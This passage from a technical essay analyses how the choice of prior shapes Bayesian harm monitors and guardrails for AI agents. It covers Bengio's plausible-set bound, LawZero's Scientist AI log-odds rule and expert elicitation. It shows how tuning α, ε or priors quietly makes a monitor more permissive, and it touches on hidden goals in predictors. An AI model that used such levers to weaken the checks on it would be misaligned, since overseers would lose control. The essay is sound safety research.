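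The result shows that the invariance theorem for prediction doesn't extend to systems whose actions affect what they observe. It doesn't predict how a real monitor will fail, because nobody would pick the rigged language by accident. But a harm monitor's decisions do affect some of what it observes. If it blocks every deletion in a folder with outside links, it gets no data on how many of them would have been harmless. Leike and Hutter note that adding deliberate exploration can help, but their agent would then have to take actions it predicts will be extremely damaging or dangerous. A monitor's designer can more safely run some of the blocked commands on a disposable copy of the system.

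### When evidence removes the prior's influence

The standard reply to all these difficulties is that the starting point stops mattering once enough evidence arrives. The strongest general result behind it is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, state it for two sets of probabilities, P and Q, over an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Here a 1 can stand for a harmful action. Under two conditions, the following holds with probability 1 according to Q:

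**the largest difference between P(E | record) and Q(E | record), over all events E, shrinks to 0 as the record grows**

The first condition is that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. If an event has probability zero under P but not under Q, no amount of shared evidence can make the two agree on it. The second is that both sets of probabilities are countably additive, meaning the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Savage's theory doesn't require this, and Pomatto and colleagues show that without it, two people can satisfy all of his axioms, start with compatible opinions and still disagree forever.

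*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates the theorem with two people who hold different priors about a coin's bias and both eventually learn it. A monitor's estimate can likewise approach the true rate of harm, whatever its prior, when harm happens often enough to count. If 100 of 100,000 logged deletions did harm, the uniform and Jeffreys priors lead to estimates that differ by only half a percent.

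The theorem sets no time limit, however, and it concerns differences between probabilities, whereas a guardrail depends on ratios. Probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 differ by only 0.005 percentage points, but the second doubles the likelihood ratio needed to block. The phrase "with probability 1" also allows exceptions, including a record that never shows any harm.

### When no harm has been observed

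Beta distributions make the no-harm case easy to calculate. A Beta(a, b) prior has a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) and an average of a / (a + b). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1) and the Jeffreys prior is Beta(0.5, 0.5). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) interprets such a prior as equivalent to having already seen a + b trials, of which a were harmful.

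If actions are independent and all have harm rate p, the probability of n harmless actions in a row is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the prior density by this gives p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−1), which is the Beta(a, b + n) distribution. Its average is the probability that the next action is harmful:

**probability of harm after n clean actions = a / (a + b + n)**

This becomes the monitor's prior for the next command. Clean actions increase the fraction's denominator but not its numerator, so as n grows, the ratio between two monitors' estimates approaches the ratio of their values of a.

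| Prior on the harm rate | Average at the start | After 10,000 clean actions | Likelihood ratio then needed to block, cost ratio 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,002 | 100 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,002 | 200 |
| Beta(1, 999) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 110 |
| Beta(0.1, 99.9) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 101,000 | 1,010 |

After 10,000 clean actions, a monitor that started from the uniform prior blocks a command with a likelihood ratio of 150, while one that started from the Jeffreys prior allows it. After a million clean actions, their estimated probabilities of harm would be about 1 in 1 million and 1 in 2 million, and the first would remain about twice the second however long the clean record gets.

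This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which doesn't cover an endless clean record here. Both priors give such a record probability zero, because neither gives any probability to a harm rate of exactly zero. On such a record, even the absolute differences between the two priors' predictions persist if we look far enough ahead. After any long clean run, the uniform prior implies about a 50% chance of at least one harmful action in another run of the same length, while the Jeffreys prior implies about 29%.

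The last two priors in the table start with the same average, so a reviewer who checked only that number would think them equivalent. But the evidence makes them disagree. After 10,000 clean actions their estimates differ about ninefold, and the gap approaches tenfold with more. Beta(0.1, 99.9) starts with about a 53% chance that the harm rate is below 1 in 100,000, compared with only 1% for Beta(1, 999). Beta(0.1, 99.9) balances those tiny rates with a small chance of rates far above 1 in 1,000, which a clean record eliminates, leaving the tiny ones.

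People who want to avoid priors altogether often use the rule of three, which says that after n actions with no harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on the harm rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were 3/n, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing n clean actions in a row. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when someone reports an operation with no complications so far. Ten thousand clean actions give a limit of about 1 in 3,300, and it takes 3 million to lower the limit to 1 in a million.

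The uniform prior gives an upper limit on the harm rate of about 3 / (n + 1) after n clean actions. This is almost the same as the limit from the rule of three, which uses no prior. The Jeffreys prior gives a limit of about 1.9/n, so a developer could claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 after about 19,000 clean actions instead of the 30,000 that the rule of three requires. Developers who want to finish sooner therefore have a reason to choose the Jeffreys prior.

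The figure of 3/n is also an upper limit, not a best estimate, and using it as a cautious estimate can make a risk look smaller. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, tested positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. Hers was the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on how often the test gave false positives, and it had not yet given one. With the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder was about 2%. After consulting medical experts, Smith and his colleagues chose a Beta(1, 999) prior, which gave a false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and raised her chance to about 5%. Similarly, a designer who overstates how often a monitor blocks harmless commands will underestimate the danger of the commands it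 blocks.

### The case for a published rule

Without a formal rule, the prior usually comes from somebody's opinion, and the people who know most about a product often work for the company that sells it. Berger gives this as the reason drug regulators prefer objective methods to the judgment of a manufacturer's scientists. He also describes working on a statistical model of car fuel economy that had roughly 3,000 unknowns and bore on government regulation. His team had to ask engineers about the unknowns for which there were no data, and different engineers almost never gave overlapping distributions. The team used formal priors for the other unknowns, including the most politically contentious ones. Anyone could reproduce those priors, and no car maker could adjust them to suit itself. Similarly, a developer required to use a published rule for a harm monitor could not quietly enter a lower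 prior to reduce interruptions.

Formal priors can also perform well in tests. Berger helped a psychiatrist estimate the probability that a patient with a positive test result has the disease, using Jeffreys priors for the disease's prevalence and for the test's rates of true and false positives. The same calculation gives the probability that a blocked command is dangerous. In simulations that used only 20 cases to estimate each rate, Berger's 95% intervals missed the true answer between 4.7% and 5.6% of the time. They came closer to the intended 5% than all three standard methods in two of the three settings he reports. But the rates in those simulations ranged from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10, so the results are weak evidence of how the intervals would perform at harm rates near 1 in 10,000.

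Kadane (2006) replied that this kind of analysis isn't objective, since Berger admits that the choice of statistical model is subjective. Kadane added that the illusion of objectivity isn't worth its drawbacks. Berger agrees that no analysis is fully objective, but defends the word "objective" partly because people outside statistics respect it. That is a poor reason to use it for a safety product, because those people may trust the label without knowing that another equally "objective" rule would have halved the estimate.

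A developer that chooses a formal rule after seeing the results can also pick the one that gives the answer it wants. Berger criticises analysts who rescale an unknown and then apply a uniform prior to the new scale, because this hides a choice of prior. He is harsher about those who adjust a prior until the answer "looks nice". He proposes a single recommended prior for each standard problem, which is close to Jeffreys's idea of settling the matter by agreement. For a monitor, the agreement would have to cover the scale, the list of possibilities and, for a description-length prior, the programming language. A regulator that picked the Jeffreys prior over the uniform one would still be deciding that, after 10,000 clean actions, a command with a likelihood ratio of 150 should run, but it would do so in public, before any developer knew whose product would benefit.

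## The prior inside a Bayesian guardrail

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors have proposed two guardrails that place a prior on theories of how the world works, so each needs a way to decide when the theories disagree. Both have mathematical guarantees that depend on a prior somebody has to choose.

### Blocking on the most pessimistic plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* introduces its rule with the example of a committee. Every member has a theory that fits the data, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could approve a dangerous action if the right member is in the minority. If the committee instead acts on the theory that predicts the most harm, its estimate of harm will be at least as high as the right member's.

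Bengio had sketched the idea in February 2024, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, where an AI rejects an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts major harm from it. The rule needs a definition of "plausible", because some theory or other will predict disaster from anything. The later paper ranks the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest and keeps a theory in the plausible set if

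**its posterior ≥ α × (its own posterior + the posteriors of all theories ranked above it)**

The designer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. The guardrail then takes the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts, and blocks the action if that figure exceeds the blocking threshold.

Suppose a monitor has three theories about a deletion command.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | In the set if α is 1/100? | In the set if α is 1/100,000? |
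|---|---|---|---|---|
| The command stays inside its folder | 90% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| It follows links, but only to files with backups | 9.99% | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| It follows links into live files | 0.01% | 60% | No | Yes |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is about 0.2%. With the larger α, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is 1%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold lets the command run. With the smaller α, the set also includes the third theory, which adds almost nothing to the average but under which the probability of harm is 60%, so the guardrail blocks the command. If the third theory's prior had been a twentieth as large, it would have stayed out of the set even with the smaller α, and the command would have run.

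### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee depends on a limit to how far bad luck can lower the true theory's posterior. When the true theory generates the data, 1 divided by its posterior never rises on average. The researchers compare this quantity to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding, which has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting price. The true theory's posterior therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its prior. A set that admits theories with posteriors that low will almost certainly include the true one.

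Proposition 4.5 turns this into a bound on harm. If δ is the chance of failure that the designer will accept, then

**if α < δ × prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm in the set**

The bound holds at every moment and for every proposed action. It also holds when earlier events influence later ones, as when an agent's actions change what it sees next. The paper's simpler bound, Proposition 3.3, uses only the theory whose posterior probability multiplied by its predicted harm is highest. It requires independent observations and holds only after an unspecified amount of data.

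The condition on α includes the prior of the true theory, which nobody knows. Suppose a description-length prior gives the true theory a weight of 2^(−30), about 1 in a billion, and δ is 1%. Then α must be below about 1 in 107 billion. Even if the leading theory has half the posterior, a set with that α can hold up to about 74 billion theories, and the guardrail blocks if any one of them predicts enough harm. Thirty bits, less than four characters of ordinary text, is very short for a theory of the world. A theory that takes 1,000 bits, about one line of text, would need an α below 10^(−303).

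Evidence removes theories from the set. Suppose harm occurs in 0.1% of deletions, and a rival theory with the same prior as the true one puts the rate at 1%. With α at 1 in 107 billion, the rival drops out after about 3,800 logged deletions on average. If both rates are ten times lower, it drops out after about 38,000 deletions.

Evidence can't remove a theory that fits everything in the log as well as the true theory does. One such theory might copy the true one and add that deletions will destroy live files once the company changes its backup provider. The likelihood ratio between the two is 1 until the change happens, so their relative weight stays as the prior set it. Once the true theory has most of the posterior, the rival can still block deletions unless its program is about 37 bits longer than the true theory's. The researchers list this kind of overcaution first among their open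 problems and suggest having a mentor show the agent harmless ways to behave.

Keeping unproven rivals in the set also helps when the data can't distinguish between theories. For example, a log might record all the harm that deletions do, or only the harm that users report. As long as both readings predict the same entries, more logging can't show which is correct. A guardrail that relies on the leading theory could settle permanently on the wrong reading, whereas a small enough α is very likely to keep both in the set, so that the guardrail still takes the more worrying one into account.

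A designer who wants fewer interruptions can raise the blocking threshold, which is an open decision to accept more risk. Raising α can have much the same effect, though it looks like a technical setting. It removes improbable theories from the set, and if those are the ones that predict harm, the monitor blocks less.

### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested the rule on a simulated slot machine, or bandit, with ten levers. Each lever has some of ten possible features, and its average payout is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists counts as a theory, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over them. The agent learns about the list from the noisy payout of each pull.

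If a payout exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the levers with the highest payouts are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with several blocking thresholds and values of α.

| Guardrail | Figure it compares with the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true probability of an explosion | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 10% |
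| Average | The average over all theories, weighted by posterior | No deaths at low thresholds; at higher ones, frequent deaths and generally less reward than cheating |
| Proposition 3.3 | The figure from one plausible, cautious theory | Few deaths and little reward |
| Proposition 4.5 | The highest figure in the plausible set | With α near 1, few blocks and many deaths; with α near 0, almost everything blocked, few deaths and little reward |

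With middling values of α, the pessimistic rule did about as well as the simple average, and sometimes did worse, with more deaths and less reward. Raising α generally increased both reward and deaths. But at a 10% threshold and a high α, the agent died so early that its reward fell. Even the cheating guardrail did badly at that threshold, because 25 pulls that each carry a 10% risk give a 93% chance of an explosion.

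The bound also held more often than the theory guarantees when α was large, but the guardrail's overestimates came mostly from safer levers, where they matter less. For levers with a true 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually led the guardrail to underestimate the danger.

The prior in the experiment was also exactly right, because the researchers picked each hidden list at random from the same 1,024 lists that the agent considered equally likely. With a prior of 1 in 1,024 on the truth, a 99% guarantee requires an α below about 1 in 100,000, and any α above 1 in 1,024 gives no guarantee. A designer of a real monitor couldn't calculate either threshold, and the experiment didn't test what happens when the prior is wrong.

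### When the true theory is missing

The guarantee fails completely if the true theory has a prior of zero, which happens when nobody has put it on the list. The requirement that the list include the true theory is called realizability. The researchers show why it matters with an example equivalent to tossing a fair coin. Suppose the only two theories on the list say that heads comes up 70% of the time and 30% of the time. The tosses favour one theory for a while and then the other, so the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in each. If heads stands for harm, the plausible set will sometimes contain only the 30% theory, and the guardrail's supposed upper limit will then be well below the true 50%.

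*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the paper, objects mainly to realizability, the assumption that the list of theories contains a correct one. It points out that no weaker version of the bound applies if the true theory is missing. It also argues that checking the assumption is circular, because a developer would first have to know that the system understands the world well enough to predict harm, which is what the guarantee was supposed to provide.

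The first point is right about the bound. With independent observations, the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth, but "closest" means best at predicting the record. A theory can predict a long run of harmless deletions very well and be badly wrong about the first harmful one. The charge of circularity is slightly overstated, because a developer can detect some failures without knowing the truth. If the guardrail's upper limit for a kind of action is 1% and 30 out of 1,000 such actions do harm, the list of theories is almost certainly missing something. For harms that occur once in 10,000 actions, though, this check requires a very long record.

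LawZero's newer proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), expands the list to include theories of any length in natural language, mathematics or computer code. Bengio and colleagues argue that every known scientific model could be expressed this way, so a correct theory should be somewhere on the list. Including it raises its prior above zero, but the prior may still be tiny. If the shortest correct theory takes a million bits, a description-length prior gives it a weight of 2^(−1,000,000), and no designer could use an α small enough for Proposition 4.5.

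A theory on the list can also be missed in practice. No computer can work through every theory, so the plan is to train a neural network to estimate the posterior. In the 2024 essay, Bengio called missing hypotheses the "really serious danger" of this approach. The network will rarely generate a theory to which it wrongly gives almost no weight, so the mistake stays hidden. If it wrongly rates a theory as plausible, it will be too cautious, but comparing the theory with the data can expose the mistake. Bengio proposed searching more widely among hypotheses and making sure the system takes into account every theory in the scientific literature.

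### LawZero's division between facts and values

LawZero's proposed system, the Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that estimates the probability that statements about the world are true. The training data presents most human writing as a record that somebody made a claim, so the predictor has to explain the claim rather than believe or imitate it. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the predictor as a way to evaluate other AI systems' actions and block the harmful ones.

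The design tries to separate facts from values. In a non-technical overview of the project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) start from the principle that an AI can understand the world without preferring one outcome to another. People supply the values by choosing which harmful event the guardrail should prevent and how much residual risk to accept. Bengio and colleagues describe both choices as normative. The 2024 essay suggested that a democratic process or the Universal Declaration of Human Rights might help define harm.

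The prior belongs on the factual side. According to Remark 3.9 of the paper, it is "intended to be broad and epistemically neutral", as with a description-length prior. Bayesian updating then scores each theory only by how well it explains the data, according to the remark, and not by what would happen if people used the resulting predictor. The formal definition of the prior requires every causal model to have some weight, however small, and the sources of random noise to be independent, but it doesn't require neutrality.

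The formal case for neutrality uses shuffles, which rearrange the possible futures while leaving the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Bengio and colleagues prove that an exact posterior treats shuffled futures alike, so it can't favour one of them for its own sake. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down a step at a time, and the published prediction influences its direction. A predictor that treats shuffled futures alike can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5.

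This is a useful restriction on hidden goals, but it holds for any prior, even a rigged one, because the prior determines which shuffles count. If a prior gives disaster a probability of 1 in 1,000, no shuffle can swap disaster with safety, and the proof doesn't show whether that figure is fair. The paper says the property provides "neutrality only up to the evenness of the prior". It also warns that the prior or the data collection "might themselves be engineered" to steer the system towards harm, a danger its guarantees don't cover.

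Someone could tilt the prior without meaning to. Description length depends on the language, as the previous section explained, and on what the language can refer to. Bengio noted in 2024 that a published theory gets a shorter description because a program can cite it instead of writing it out. Picking one document from a library of a million takes about 20 bits. If an unpublished theory takes 1,000 bits to write out, its prior is 2^980 times smaller than that of a theory the program can cite. Bengio considered this an advantage because it makes the system less likely to overlook a danger that people have already described. But whoever compiles the library also helps set the prior, and a hazard known only to a company's own engineers may start with almost no weight.

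The prior also affects the part of the design that LawZero leaves to human values. People define the harmful event, but a few words can't settle every case, so the predictor sensibly considers several interpretations. The prior and the training data determine how much weight each one gets. Suppose people define harm as "destroying someone's work". A deletion might have a 0.1% chance of harm if only permanent losses count, and a 10% chance if losses that a backup could restore also count. If the broader interpretation gets a weight of 10%, the overall estimate is about 1%. If it gets 60%, the estimate is about 6%, enough to cross a 5% threshold.

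LawZero's main safety theorem doesn't correct for a bad prior either. It limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

**chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R**

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because a dangerous predictor would have to make many coordinated mistakes that training doesn't encourage. They concede that neither can be computed directly in practice.

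In this theorem, a predictor is dangerous if its guarded use would raise the probability of harm too much according to the exact posterior, not according to the real world. If the prior assigns almost no risk to links to live files, and the data don't correct it, a predictor that reproduces this error is accurate by the theorem's standard, and its decisions can count as safe even when the files disappear.

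LawZero states that the argument rests on assumptions and isn't an absolute guarantee. The argument addresses the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, but it doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or the safety of larger agentic systems built around the predictor. These limits are reasonable for a theorem about hidden goals, but they exclude much of what a harm monitor has to get right, including the honest mistake of allowing a disastrous deletion because the monitor's prior probability of harm was too low.

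If LawZero can train the predictor as it describes, the training signal won't favour answers for their consequences, so that part of the system does separate facts from values. But the people who choose the prior and the data still influence which risks look large, even if their choices are called epistemic.

### Blocking on a rise in the odds

The LawZero guardrail doesn't look for the most pessimistic theory. It compares the predictor's estimate of harm if the system releases an answer with its estimate if the system withholds it. For a monitor, releasing would mean letting an agent's action run. The rule is

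**block when log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ threshold**

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so a fixed rise in log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Suppose the threshold corresponds to a tenfold increase in the odds.

| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Odds multiplied by | Extra harms per million releases | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 10 | 0.009 | Block |
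| 5% | 34% | 10 | About 290,000 | Block |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 | 11 | 1,000 | Block |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 in 100 | 1.1 | 1,000 | Allow |

The rule treats the first two rows as equally serious, although the second adds about 33 million times as much risk. Blocking in the first row is worthwhile only if the harm is at least 110 million times as bad as a needless block. In the second row, the harm needs to be only more than about 3.4 times as bad. Human extinction may easily meet the first threshold, so it is useful that the rule blocks when a tiny risk has just grown tenfold, but the rule makes little sense when the harm is lost files.

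In the last two rows, both actions add the same risk, 1 in 1,000, but the guardrail blocks one and allows the other because the background risk differs. A prior with a higher background risk can therefore make this guardrail more permissive, whereas it would make one with a fixed blocking threshold stricter. The definition of harm matters for the same reason. "Someone at the company loses files this year" has a much higher background risk than "this command destroys live files", so a given deletion raises the odds of the first by a smaller multiple.

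When harm can come only from the action itself, the risk of withholding is zero and its log-odds are minus infinity. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues raise any probability below a small floor, ε, to ε, but they don't give its value. If ε is 1 in a million, a tenfold limit allows a deletion with a risk of up to about 1 in 100,000. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the same limit allows a risk of almost 1%. The engineer who chooses ε therefore has more influence over the accepted risk than the people who set the tenfold limit, who might not realize this. An ε of 1 in a million would also erase the difference in the first row of the table, because both probabilities would become 1 in a million.

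Small increases can also compound. If they do, 100 releases that each multiply the odds of harm by 1.05 together multiply the odds by about 130, though no single release came near the limit. The paper therefore sets a second threshold, for the excess risk of the whole deployment. It doesn't prove that the rule for single releases keeps the total below that threshold, and leaves developers to check or assume this for each system.

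### When blocking does harm

Comparing every release with doing nothing works best when doing nothing is safe. This was true in the bandit experiment, where an episode ended without an explosion if the guardrail rejected every lever. Bengio and colleagues explicitly treat withholding as the conservative option, and write that the threshold needs a separate analysis when withholding carries its own risk.

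An AI agent working on a computer often faces risks whether it acts or not. Suppose a hospital's server is running out of disk space and an agent asks to delete old log files. The deletion has a 2% chance of destroying something important, but it would prevent a server failure that has a 10% chance of happening if nobody frees the space. If the harmful event is defined to include both kinds of damage, deleting the files lowers the risk, and the rule allows it. If the definition covers only lost files, perhaps because the people who wrote it never thought about full disks, deleting them raises the risk from almost zero to 2%, and the rule probably blocks it.

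Including the risk of doing nothing in the definition creates a different problem, because the rule then tolerates more added risk when doing nothing is more dangerous. If withholding has a 3% risk and releasing has a 20% risk, the odds rise about eightfold, so a tenfold limit allows the action even though it adds 17 percentage points of risk.

For agents, Bengio and colleagues call for a conservative default action or policy that takes over when the proposed action looks too risky. Somebody has to work out the safe default for each task, and it can change from one step to the next. Before an agent starts moving a database to a new server, the safe default is to leave everything alone. Halfway through, with some records on each machine and customers still placing orders, stopping may be worse than finishing the move or reversing it.

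## Eliciting a prior from experts

Elicitation is a structured procedure for turning experts' judgments into probability distributions. Unlike formal rules and description-length priors, it uses what engineers already know about how deletions go wrong. Engineers, ecologists and regulators have long used it where records are sparse. The organisers of an elicitation also make choices, some of which can change the prior more than replacing an expert would.

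### From a question to a distribution

A company that wants a prior for deletion commands in test environments first needs a panel of experts. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues report in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that groups of 5 to 12 people usually judge better than individuals, and that larger groups add little. They recommend a varied panel over an eminent one because age, experience and reputation rarely predict who will judge best.

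The panel then needs a question with a definite answer, such as "Of the next 100,000 deletions proposed in test environments, how many would destroy files that nobody can restore within a day?" A question like "How risky are deletions?" is too vague. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) say in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* that writing such precise questions usually takes more time than anything else. They suggest describing a measurement that is possible in principle, even if nobody can make it in practice.

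A facilitator then trains the experts by explaining how to express uncertainty as probabilities, warning about common biases and sharing the available evidence. Each expert answers in private, so that nobody copies a confident colleague. Hemming and colleagues use four questions to get the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and the expert's confidence that the range contains the truth. Earlier research found that this format led to less overconfidence than asking for fixed percentiles.

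An analyst fits a distribution to each expert's answers. If an expert gives a median of about 70 harmful deletions per 100,000, with a 5% chance of fewer than 5 and a 5% chance of more than 300, the fitted prior is roughly Beta(1, 999), which has an average of 1 in 1,000. A second expert might give a median below 1 but still allow a 5% chance of more than 500. Those answers are close to Beta(0.1, 99.9), which has the same average, so organisers who asked only for averages would miss the difference.

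Some experts answer zero, which a continuous distribution can't represent. Hemming and colleagues suggest replacing a lowest value of zero with 0.00001, a best estimate of zero with 0.0001 and a highest value of zero with 0.001. For a harm rate, an expert's best estimate of "never" then becomes 1 in 10,000, a figure the analyst supplied.

### Three protocols

The Sheffield framework, known as SHELF, ends in a distribution the experts agree on. They compare their private distributions, discuss the differences, and then agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Nobody has to give up a personal view, but a senior or talkative member can still influence the result, and SHELF doesn't score the experts against known answers.

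Roger Cooke's classical model does score them. Experts answer the real questions and usually 10 to 15 seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If those percentiles are well calibrated, the truth should fall below the lowest 5% of the time, above the highest 5% of the time, and in each of the two ranges between them 45% of the time. An expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by chance. A second score, for information, rewards concentrated distributions, so that nobody can win by giving enormous ranges. Then

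**weight ∝ accuracy score × information score**

Suppose two equally informative experts answer ten seed questions. For the first, one true answer falls below the expert's lowest percentile, one above the highest and four in each of the two middle ranges, which gives an accuracy score of about 0.83. For the second, three fall below, three above and two in each middle range, which gives about 0.002. The first expert gets about 460 times as much weight, and analysts often drop experts like the second. Hemming and colleagues note that the method could also fail an expert whose medians were exactly right on nine questions out of ten, because it counts all nine answers as falling in the same range.

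The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) puts a discussion between two rounds of private estimates and usually gives the second-round answers equal weight. It can run entirely by email, so it is cheaper than a series of interviews.

### How the combining rule changes the prior

Suppose three experts put the chance that a deletion is harmful at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. If the folder has outside links, which carry the usual likelihood ratio of 20, the monitor's decision depends on how the analyst combines the three estimates.

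| Combining rule | Prior | Posterior, likelihood ratio 20 | Decision at a 5% threshold | Likelihood ratio needed to block, cost ratio 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the probabilities | 3.4% | 41% | Block | 0.3 |
| Median | 0.1% | 2% | Allow | 10 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.1% | 2% | Allow | 10 |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the most worried expert's estimate. If the first expert lowers their figure from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, the mean barely changes, but if the third raises theirs from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5, it doubles. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so the first expert's revision cuts it from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,500. If any expert gives an estimate of zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the others estimate.

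The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the experts may be right and nobody knows which. If each has a one-third chance of being right, the laws of probability give 3.4%. The geometric mean makes more sense if the experts are making noisy estimates from much the same evidence, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It also gives the same answer after updating on the folder's links, 2%, whether the experts update before the analyst combines their estimates or the analyst updates the combined estimate. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 24% instead of 41%, because the analyst has not given extra weight to the expert who thought such evidence more likely.

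Data can settle some of these disagreements quickly. If each expert is certain of their own rate, a hundred harmless deletions in a row almost rule out the third expert's rate, and a pooled estimate falls from 3.4% to about 0.05%. The rule for combining estimates matters most for harms too rare to test this way.

When experts give whole distributions, many analysts average their percentiles, which is a mistake. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts with 90% ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints produces a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the distributions instead keeps probability on both experts' ranges. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that percentile averaging failed a calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 panels.

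### Overconfidence and performance weights

Most experts give ranges that are too narrow. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts about quantities in their own fields. Too many of the true values fell at the extremes of the experts' distributions. Cooke and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the 530 experts in a nearly identical dataset failed a calibration test at the 5% level. In Hemming and colleagues' study of forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, 35 of 58 participants failed.

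An overconfident prior changes slowly in response to evidence. Beta(10, 9,990) and Beta(1, 999) both have an average of 1 in 1,000, but the first has a much narrower range. After 10,000 harmless actions, the estimated chance of harm is still 1 in 2,000 with the first prior, compared with 1 in 11,000 with the second.

If some experts are reliably better than others, weighting them by performance should help. Researchers usually test this by calculating the weights from some of the seed questions and scoring the combined forecast on the rest. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the set to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42, which would happen by chance less than once in 5 million tries. They also found bigger differences in skill in the real panels than in panels whose members' answers had been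 randomly shuffled, so luck and tiredness don't explain why some experts score so badly.

Cooke invented the method he was testing, and earlier results were less clear. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none across 40. These researchers tested the weights by leaving out one seed question at a time, which Colson and Cooke argue convincingly is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and half the tosses land heads. The two experts deserve equal weight. But leaving out one tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the pool gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. Leaving out a head favors the second expert in the same way, so the pool always underestimates the result that was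 left out.

Weighting experts by performance adds only a modest gain in accuracy. When Cooke and colleagues compared point forecasts, the plain average of experts' medians typically had errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted pool, and 1.46 times as large as those of an equal-weighted pool of full distributions. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for distributions and combining them properly, and weighting reduced the typical error by only about another 12%. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted pools had slightly lower accuracy scores than the equal-weighted ones (0.43 against 0.54) but did better overall because their distributions were narrower. A narrower distribution is useful if it is right, but for a harm monitor that benefit is smaller than the harm from leaving out a real danger.

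The weights can also depend heavily on the seed questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Only eight experts ever received any weight, and seven of them had weights that ranged from zero to 100%. Whoever picks the seed questions for a monitor's panel could therefore be choosing which expert sets the prior. Hemming and colleagues found that performance weights improved the typical reef panel's score but did not guarantee an improvement. They see the main benefit as a check on whatever combination of expert judgments the analyst uses.

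### How nuclear regulators use expert disagreement

In the 1980s, two large studies estimated earthquake risk at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States and reached significantly different answers. In response, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two other sponsors set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, US plant operators used the committee's procedure, now also called SSHAC, to reassess their earthquake risks.

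SSHAC is meant to represent the range of informed technical opinion without forcing agreement. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) call for the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it and its outer limits. Unlike classical elicitation, SSHAC is designed on the assumption that experts need to learn before they can answer. In the most common kind of full study, a small technical team gathers the data at a first workshop, hears advocates of rival models defend them at a second, and presents its own draft model for criticism at a third. The team then gives each model it keeps a weight and explains why.

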